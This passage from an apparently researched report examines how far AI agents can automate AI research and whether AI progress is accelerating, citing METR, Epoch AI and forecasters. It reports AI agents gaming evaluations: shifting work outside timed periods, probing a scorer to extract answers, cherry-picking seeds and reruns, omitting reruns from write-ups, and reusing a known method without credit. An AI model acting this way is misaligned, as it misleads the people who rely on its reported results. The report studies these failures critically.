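The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas were good enough to accept, but these produced only 50 to 60 per cent of the speedup. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target score, which saves time in the contest but does not help train other models.

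Agents can find more improvements in code that fewer people have worked on. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used to improve his own training code. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut training time by 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed all of them when tuning the code by hand, though he didn't consider them groundbreaking research.

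Newer models can also find ideas that older ones miss. In a contest to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5 cut it to 1.83 seconds by starting the training on shrunken images, a trick from other image contests that nobody had used in this one. The timings during its runs had suggested a gain of 22 per cent, but only 7.6 per cent remained after an audit, because Fable 5 had moved some of the work outside the timed period and added an untimed pause to let the chip cool down.

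### Solving a set problem

Other tests fix the goal and the score but let the AI choose the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the AI safety problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. A method's score is the share it recovers of the performance gap between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model trained on correct answers is right 80 per cent of the time, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent recovers half of the gap.

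Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison favours the agents, because they had many more working hours, began with the researchers' code and could invent methods instead of tuning old ones. It still shows that agents can find good methods by themselves when a program scores the results and each training run takes less than two hours.

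People helped by giving each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. Agents did worse when given more detailed guidance, such as a fixed workflow or a ready-made list of ideas. Wen and colleagues suggest that good research may depend less on taste than on trying enough different things. This is plausible when an experiment takes two hours on a small model, but a laboratory can't try everything if each experiment occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

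The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They also retrained models from many random starting points and kept those that happened to score highest. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

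The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data the agents hadn't used to develop it, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

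### Inventing a method

When GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, it adapted a recipe that OpenAI had already tested. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by Epoch AI, in which Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each agent received 3,000 hours of GPU time and had no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. People had recently invented SDPO, and neither agent had seen it.

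On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training. After Epoch AI adjusted for this, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from methods that were not new to Sol. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, which made their results look better than they were. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost 1.9 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out Sol's reruns entirely. A laboratory that trusted such a write-up might build on a method that does nothing, so people have to check every result, which uses up some of the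 time the agent saves.

Cheating also makes agents' abilities harder to measure. METR tested Sol before its release and estimated the length of the tasks it could complete. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, but concluded that Sol doesn't make fully automated AI research possible.

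Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, so the test no longer measured invention. Neither model fully matched SDPO. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. These results suggest that agents can struggle to make a method work even when they know its main idea.

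### Open-ended research

In open-ended research, agents have no score they can use to check whether they are getting closer to an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions and write papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

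The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes several failures of judgement. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human reviewers later found, the agents mostly added caveats to their papers instead of running better experiments. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although they could see how much was left and had been told to spend it.

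Anthropic's results for open-ended work look much better. In May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76 per cent of the company's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. But some open-ended tasks have a clear test of success. A session might begin with a vague request to find out why training jobs keep crashing, and everyone can tell the problem is fixed when the crashes stop. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had no such clear sign that they had succeeded.

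Anthropic also studied judgement more directly, by asking its models to choose the next step in real research sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and showed the models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

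These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure also applies to Mythos Preview, researchers would have to choose badly at over two-thirds of such moments for its suggestions to be better than theirs more than half of the time. Still, the rise from 51 to 64 per cent suggests that the models' judgement is improving. A laboratory could already use them for second opinions if its researchers could tell when to take the advice.

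### Why agents gain quickly and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty explain the agents' uneven results by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks the low apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the high ones. Their equation gives the share of apples left on the tree:

share left = λ × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds the remaining apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

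Suppose, as an invented example, that agents can find 30 per cent of the possible improvements. For every $1,000 spent, agents find about 10 per cent of the remaining improvements that they can find, while people find about 1 per cent of all the remaining improvements.

| Budget | Improvements found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 12% | 5% |
| $10,000 | 19% | 10% |
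| $20,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $40,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $80,000 | 30% | 55% |

Agents do better than people on small budgets, but people overtake them at about $34,000, which is the agents' expenditure horizon. Doubling the agents' budget from $40,000 to $80,000 adds almost nothing to their results. One agent might therefore do as well as one person, but two agents wouldn't do as well as two people, because both agents would look for the same easy improvements.

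The laboratory does best to start with agents and switch to people once an extra dollar would find more improvements if spent on people. In the example, it should switch after spending $13,500, when the agents have found 22 per cent of the improvements. People would have needed about $25,000 to find as many, so the agents save more than $11,000. After the switch, each dollar spent on people finds the same percentage of the remaining improvements as it would have without the agents. Progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to its old pace. Growth models in which AI multiplies researchers' productivity instead predict a lasting increase in the pace.

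The improvements agents can still find also depend on what earlier agents have already found. METR's starting point for the NanoGPT test already included some AI-written improvements, so other agents had made some of the easier ones. This may partly explain why the best horizons in that test were only two or three days of human work. Cunningham and Shetty had estimated very loosely that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work to a well-optimised problem before they stalled.

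Agents could keep improving without people if the improvements they found extended the next generation's reach, and each gain in reach led to a larger one in the following generation. The threshold for the whole loop has the same form. Whether agents can meet this condition depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond their current reach, which nobody has measured.

The research problems that are easiest for AI systems may not be the ones people find easy. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, is extraordinarily hard for people, but the goal is exact and mathematicians can check a finished proof. Anthropic obtained its result on the hypothesis after an employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) cautions that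 such general prompts can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

### How far to trust the tests

There is little evidence on less closely specified research. Epoch AI compared agents with one human invention, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers, whereas Epoch AI's list of the work involved in frontier AI research has more than sixty tasks.

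The human results were also unusually good, since SDPO worked well enough to publish and many research ideas fail. An agent that fell far short of SDPO might still have done as well as a typical human project with the same budget. To find out, researchers would have to give other people the same question, time and computing power.

Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team were known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, though they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. Bias could have made the verdicts harsher, but it can't explain why the agents left half their budget unspent. It is also less of a concern for Epoch AI's results, because they rest mainly on measured scores.

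Some of the failures may come from the software that runs the agents. A commenter on the team's essay argues that planning, budgeting and deciding when work is good enough depend on this software as well as on the model. If so, developers could fix some of the failures without training a better model. The team's members disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck too closely to their early conclusions.

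Newer models have already replaced those in most of these tests. The Decoder points out that METR's NanoGPT test didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, all of which came out before August 2026. Fable 5's success on the image classifier suggests that it might have done better than Opus 4.8 on the NanoGPT test. But newer models haven't removed the need for people. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

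### Which parts of AI research the feedback reaches

AI systems need the least human help with AI research that a laboratory can test cheaply and score reliably, such as work on kernels, on the software for running finished models, and on some post-training. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to be especially useful for improving prompts and the software around a model, because each variation costs little to try. They expect agents to struggle more with pre-training, where it is expensive to find out whether a change works at scale. Kirgis and colleagues similarly predict fast gains in efficiency, but doubt that these will lead to explosive progress.

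Anthropic argues that this would still be enough for AI progress to compound. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and most of the work in between is making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The NanoGPT contest offers some support for this view. From January 2025, contributors cut training time by 57 per cent, although no single change saved more than 8 per cent.

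However, small improvements aren't necessarily easy for agents to find. METR believes that most of the recent NanoGPT records came from original ideas, and estimates that for each 1 per cent gain, an original change takes about eight times as much effort as one copied from elsewhere. Agents working alone added only 1 to 1.5 per cent to the contest's progress. They may contribute more when working with people, which METR's test didn't measure.

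Even without good judgement, agents can strengthen the feedback from AI progress to further AI research by making models cheaper to run, but extra agents of the same kind will mostly find the same improvements. To get further, a laboratory needs either people to choose new directions or a new model that can find improvements the old one missed.

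## How strong is the feedback now, and is AI progress accelerating?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates into a rough figure for the strength of the whole feedback loop, and concluded that it was too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself but was getting stronger. Two months later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Both conclusions can be right, since a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still speed up progress a great deal.

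### From one ECI point to the next

The calculation starts with a one-point gain on the ECI and traces its effect through the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the return to research is one. To convert efficiency into capability, they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, and use Epoch AI's data on training compute and scores. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or 4.5 points per doubling.

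The loop sustains itself if each ECI point leads to at least one more. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, one more point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency and, with a return of one, about 15 per cent more research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent to sustain the loop.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the first model gave researchers no uplift and that the second gave them a fourfold uplift, the figure from Anthropic's staff poll. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point.

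At that rate, each point leads to about 0.56 of another, so the loop strength is about 0.56. The multiplier for a loop below the threshold implies that capability would grow about 2.3 times as fast in the long run as it would without the loop. This is only a calculation, and its most important input, the fourfold uplift, is generous.

### How far to trust the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also measures people's output. If labour has a weight of one-third, as assumed earlier, a fourfold uplift in output raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point. Finally, the staff were rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview. If it would have scored four points more than Opus 4.8, for example, the fourfold gain would have taken 20 points, or 7 per cent per point.

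Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, bases his estimate on the eightfold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic rather than on staff opinion. All the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

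The return to research is uncertain too. The next table shows the loop strength for three of the returns estimated earlier.

| Rise in research effort over the 16 points | Return of 0.7 | Return of 1 | Return of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 2-fold | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.38 | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the last figure is above the threshold, and it's hard to reconcile with the ECI's history. A return of 2.1 requires algorithmic efficiency to grow tenfold a year. Training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year, so at 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase in their product, the best score should have risen by about 25 points a year, but Epoch AI measured 14. If we lower the 6.5 until the predicted rise matches the measured one, the loop strength falls to about 0.67. With efficiency growing threefold a year, the same calculation gives 16 to 18 points, which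 is much closer to the measured rise.

The 9 per cent figure is also an average, so the next point could add more or less. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the effect is hard to measure over a single step. They put Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7, while the gap was 1.8 points in the data Epoch AI used in September, with each score uncertain by about two points either way.

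The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in October doesn't clearly show an increase either. If their internal model was about as capable as Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November, it was 32 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That works out to a gain of about 8 per cent per point, slightly less than before. Each point may have added a similar percentage while the models gained points faster.

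### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Naam argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, his claim implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with their figure of 0.56.

A different calculation that Cunningham and colleagues describe gives almost exactly Naam's range. A laboratory can get more research from AI by running more copies of a model or by using a better one. Older estimates of the trade-off imply that one more ECI point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. As with other inputs, their share of research spending indicates how much extra copies add. This gives

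loop strength = return to research × 6.5 × value of a point in extra copies × share of spending on AI researchers

If the return is one and AI researchers take a tenth of the budget, the result is 0.10 to 0.20. The two estimates may therefore differ because one is based on researchers' reports of uplift, which give 0.56, and the other on a small budget share, which gives much less. Counting labour as only a third of research effort lowers the uplift estimate to 0.19, close to Naam's upper figure.

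The budget calculation assumes that a laboratory spends a tenth of its budget on running AI for research, but no laboratory has published its actual share. The estimated trade-off between better models and more copies comes from two studies of different tasks and older models. This estimate could also miss the most valuable improvements, since a better model may solve a problem that no number of copies of the old one could.

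Naam's other evidence is that OpenAI's agents have produced far more activity than results. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as before, and its engineers shipped about seven times as much code, but researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments as the 2025 average. Naam acknowledges that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The number of experiments also depends on the supply of chips, and it doesn't show whether agents helped researchers choose better experiments.

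If the budget calculation is right, the loop could strengthen quickly. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used by coding agents would have strengthened its loop by almost the same factor, though from a very low starting point. By the same calculation, if a point is worth 30 per cent more copies, AI researchers would still have to take about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. If a point is worth only 15 per cent more, even a laboratory that spent its entire budget on AI researchers would fall just short.

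### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress first and then examines what caused it. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

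METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

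Part of the estimate depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that METR saw results for three such models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's is higher because it includes new models the company hadn't released. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

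Including unreleased models gives a more current picture, but it can distort comparisons between recent and earlier progress. Suppose a company usually finishes a model three months before releasing it. If we date recent models by when they were finished and older ones by when they were released, the recent period gets three extra months of progress.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. That estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, because nobody could observe Anthropic without AI over the same year. METR is confident that training compute didn't start to grow faster, which rules out one important alternative explanation, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also heard that most research still advances with AI assistance, not through work that AI does entirely on its own. Naam cites a chart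 from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a roadmap". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

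Still, METR doesn't seem to have found what it expected. According to Zvi, its team hadn't anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

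The finding also conflicts with a forecast by Anthropic. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which Naam quotes, the company estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift roughly ten times the fourfold one it had just measured. By October the reported uplift had only tripled, yet progress had almost doubled. Perhaps the forecast was too cautious, AI helped in ways that staff uplift doesn't capture, or METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

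### What public scores show

Epoch AI's public data show an earlier acceleration with a different cause. Among models without reasoning training, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether this change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to several measures of capability, with four ways of choosing the data. It found a break in the trend for the ECI and some of the other measures.

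AI tools probably don't explain that break, because they still slowed experienced developers down in METR's early 2025 trial, after the faster trend had begun. A new way of training models seems to have more than doubled the pace with little help from the feedback loop, so a similar change could cause part of a later acceleration.

Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record scores followed a nearly straight line, even though developers' use of AI grew greatly over that period. Scores in the autumn were higher than the line predicted. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The old trend predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90 per cent interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the upper edge. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a few days later.

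Anthropic's released models offer a rough check on METR's result.

| Period | First score | Last score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 126.5 | 146.9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 146.9 | 161.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 146.9 | 174 | 24 |

The last rate is about 1.9 times the first, the same as METR's estimate from internal data. But if the comparison ends with Opus 5 in July, the multiple is only 1.4. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points, and one unusually strong model can change the result considerably. Benjamin Todd ran into the same problem in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to METR's time-horizon trend, but Mythos appeared well ahead of it.

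Some of Anthropic's gain was catching up. In September 2025 its best model was three points behind OpenAI's GPT-5, and by November 2026 Anthropic held the record. The best score from any developer rose by about 22 points a year over the same period, roughly 1.5 times the earlier trend. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got a multiple of only 1.4 when it included all developers' models. METR's two proposed explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

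### Other reasons for faster progress

METR's finding about compute concerns training, so spending on experiments could still have contributed. By the Tom's Hardware estimate, Anthropic's compute bill for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. Part of that money paid to run the AI agents, and that part belongs to the feedback being measured. The rest paid for runs that would have helped human researchers too.

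The larger budget came partly from better AI, through the revenue that Claude models had earned or were expected to earn. This funding loop has different limits from the research loop, since revenue growth can slow while agents keep improving.

METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Its measure also covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI systems improve fastest. GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score, for instance, implied that it should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about four hours, but on OpenAI's own research tasks, Naam found that the figure was about 15 minutes. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure how much the score exaggerates. Still, if benchmark progress becomes twice as fast, AI's improvement at research may not speed up by as much.

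### Twice as fast, yet below the threshold

The multiplier for a loop below the threshold reconciles these findings. If AI caused 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. A loop that previously had no effect would need a strength of 0.42 to produce this in the long run. If the loop's strength was already 0.2, it would now need to be about 0.54. Both figures are well below one, and the second is close to the 0.56 from the generous calibration.

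That closeness only weakly supports the calibration, because the multiplier describes the long run and METR measured a single year. A feedback loop that had already raised the pace 1.7-fold might still be raising it, in which case the loop's strength would be greater than 0.54 and possibly above the threshold.

The pace might also fall back, as it does after any one-off gain in research productivity when φ is below one. Suppose that φ and λ are both one half, research effort normally triples every year, and new agents suddenly multiply it by four. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency doubles at once. If the agents then stop improving, the growth rate is 41 per cent above its old level after one year and 20 per cent above after two.

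The doubling itself is therefore less informative than whether the pace now levels off or keeps rising while staff, chips and training runs grow at steady rates. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

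### The data that would narrow the range

AI companies already hold most of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measures that companies could publish without revealing their methods, and three would do the most to narrow the range of estimates:

- **The training compute of models released since 2024.** Outside estimates for these models are poor, so the growth of algorithmic efficiency, and with it the return to research, rests largely on older ones. Measurements at several scales would also show how much of the gain depends on larger training runs.
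- **The share of research spending that goes to staff, experiments and running AI agents.** The share for AI agents enters the estimate twice, since it affects both the growth of research effort and the contribution of better models.
- **The contribution of AI to research results.** A company could report what share of its technical advances came from AI, or randomly give teams models of different capability to measure what an extra ECI point adds.

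Because the strength of the loop changes as agents take over more work, a single set of figures would soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to repeat the measurements, so that outsiders can estimate when the loop's strength might reach one. McCandlish said in November that within weeks Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace of progress.

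## How fast could progress become, and what would a deliberate delay change?

Companies haven't published those figures, so anyone who forecasts the pace of AI progress has to rely partly on judgement. Some forecasts are about how fast capability will grow, and others are about when AI could do AI research without people, though either could happen without the other.

### Three years of progress in one

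Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates how far AI software could improve, with a fixed number of chips, once AI can do everything a company's human researchers do. (Software here includes data and post-training as well as algorithms.) In the simulation, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, all as capable as the person and 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent.

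The simulation depends mainly on three guesses:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Loop strength after full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at the recent pace, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The median loop strength starts at 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. Adjusting for smarter models and better post-training raises it to about 4, and adjusting for fixed chips and worsening returns lowers it to 1.2. In the simulation, it keeps falling as software nears its limits. With the median values, it drops below one after a little less than two years' worth of progress, and the acceleration ends.

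The headline results depend more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback. The simulation assumes that software accounted for half of recent progress, so three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast. Under the assumed range, the initial speed-up has a 60 per cent chance of exceeding six. Ten years of progress in one year requires software to improve twenty times as fast, and the initial speed-up has a 17 per cent chance of exceeding that. The full simulation puts the chances of these two outcomes at 57 and 18 per cent.

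That initial speed-up is uncertain. Five AI researchers estimated how much such abundant labour would speed up total progress, and their answers ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between labour and experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights, 900 times as much labour would only double research effort, which would put the initial speed-up at the bottom of the researchers' range.

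### The odds before the METR report

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. They asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to match a new model with old methods. The specialists' median answer was 20 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

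The forecasters also said how their estimates would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 per cent, but the specialists' would barely move. The specialists would put the chance of a tripling above 50 per cent only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. With so few participants, one or two unusual answers could shift either median.

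Whether the pace has since tripled depends on the baseline. From September 2025 to November 2026, the best ECI score rose by about 22 points a year, nearly four times the rate before reasoning models. But Forethought treats tenfold yearly growth in effective compute as the recent norm. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase, that growth should have added about 15 points a year, which would make the latest pace only 1.5 times as fast.

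In May 2026, Clark estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement. He expected a demonstration with a weaker model sooner, perhaps within a year or two. He argued that AI can already do much of the engineering that most AI progress depends on.

Clark's main doubt was about creativity. He had seen no comparable insight from AI in the ten years since AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, surprised experts with an inventive move. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that AI has since helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. That weakens Clark's doubt for problems with an exact goal, but it is little evidence about whether AI can choose research directions. Even if Clark is right about the date, the first system to build its own successor might do so more slowly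 than people would, or at greater cost.

### Forecasts since November 2026

METR's findings at Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Zvi reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on its own research and found that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

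Zvi is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks there is a somewhat below 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Without a deliberate slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of his colleagues are correcting forecasts they should have changed months earlier.

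These forecasts aren't independent, because they come from a small community and respond largely to one report, most of whose key evidence isn't public. According to Mother Jones, most people even in that community think the most extreme risks are more likely to be years away than months.

One year of faster progress is also compatible with very different futures. Suppose the pace of AI progress has doubled over the past year. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach eight times its original pace in two more years. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, it will reach that level in nine months. If the doubling was a one-off gain, it may never reach that level.

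Naam objects that the forecasts rely on the wrong data. Between June and October, the length of OpenAI's own research tasks that agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark predicted. If he is right, AI progress may be accelerating mainly on the kinds of work that benchmarks test.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capability, the skills that help find better algorithms, from broad capability, the skills that raise economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into AI research. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew at its old pace or more slowly. Progress would probably also speed up in much of mathematics and coding, where machines can check the answers.

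For broad capability to accelerate too, algorithmic progress must speed up faster than better algorithms lose their effect on broad capability. Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 15 per cent faster but reduces the effect of further gains on broad capability by 19 per cent. Broad capability then grows about 7 per cent more slowly after each doubling (1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93), even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

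A shortage of data on practical work could cause such a loss. Cunningham and colleagues guess that there is little or no loss now, because capability has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute over a very wide range. But they measure capability with the ECI, which combines benchmarks, so this trend is weak evidence about work that is hard to score.

Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress. An AI researcher trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release. A system using that algorithm could pick up practical skills on the job, without a large data set for each one. That would remove the data shortage that had kept the acceleration narrow, but nobody knows whether optimising for benchmarks would lead to such a discovery.

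Work that depends on the physical world may still lag. Clark gives the example of drug trials, which take time however quickly AI designs the drugs. The forecasters in METR's pilot disagreed more about this than about speed. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained, partly because the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

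### Would the leader pull further ahead?

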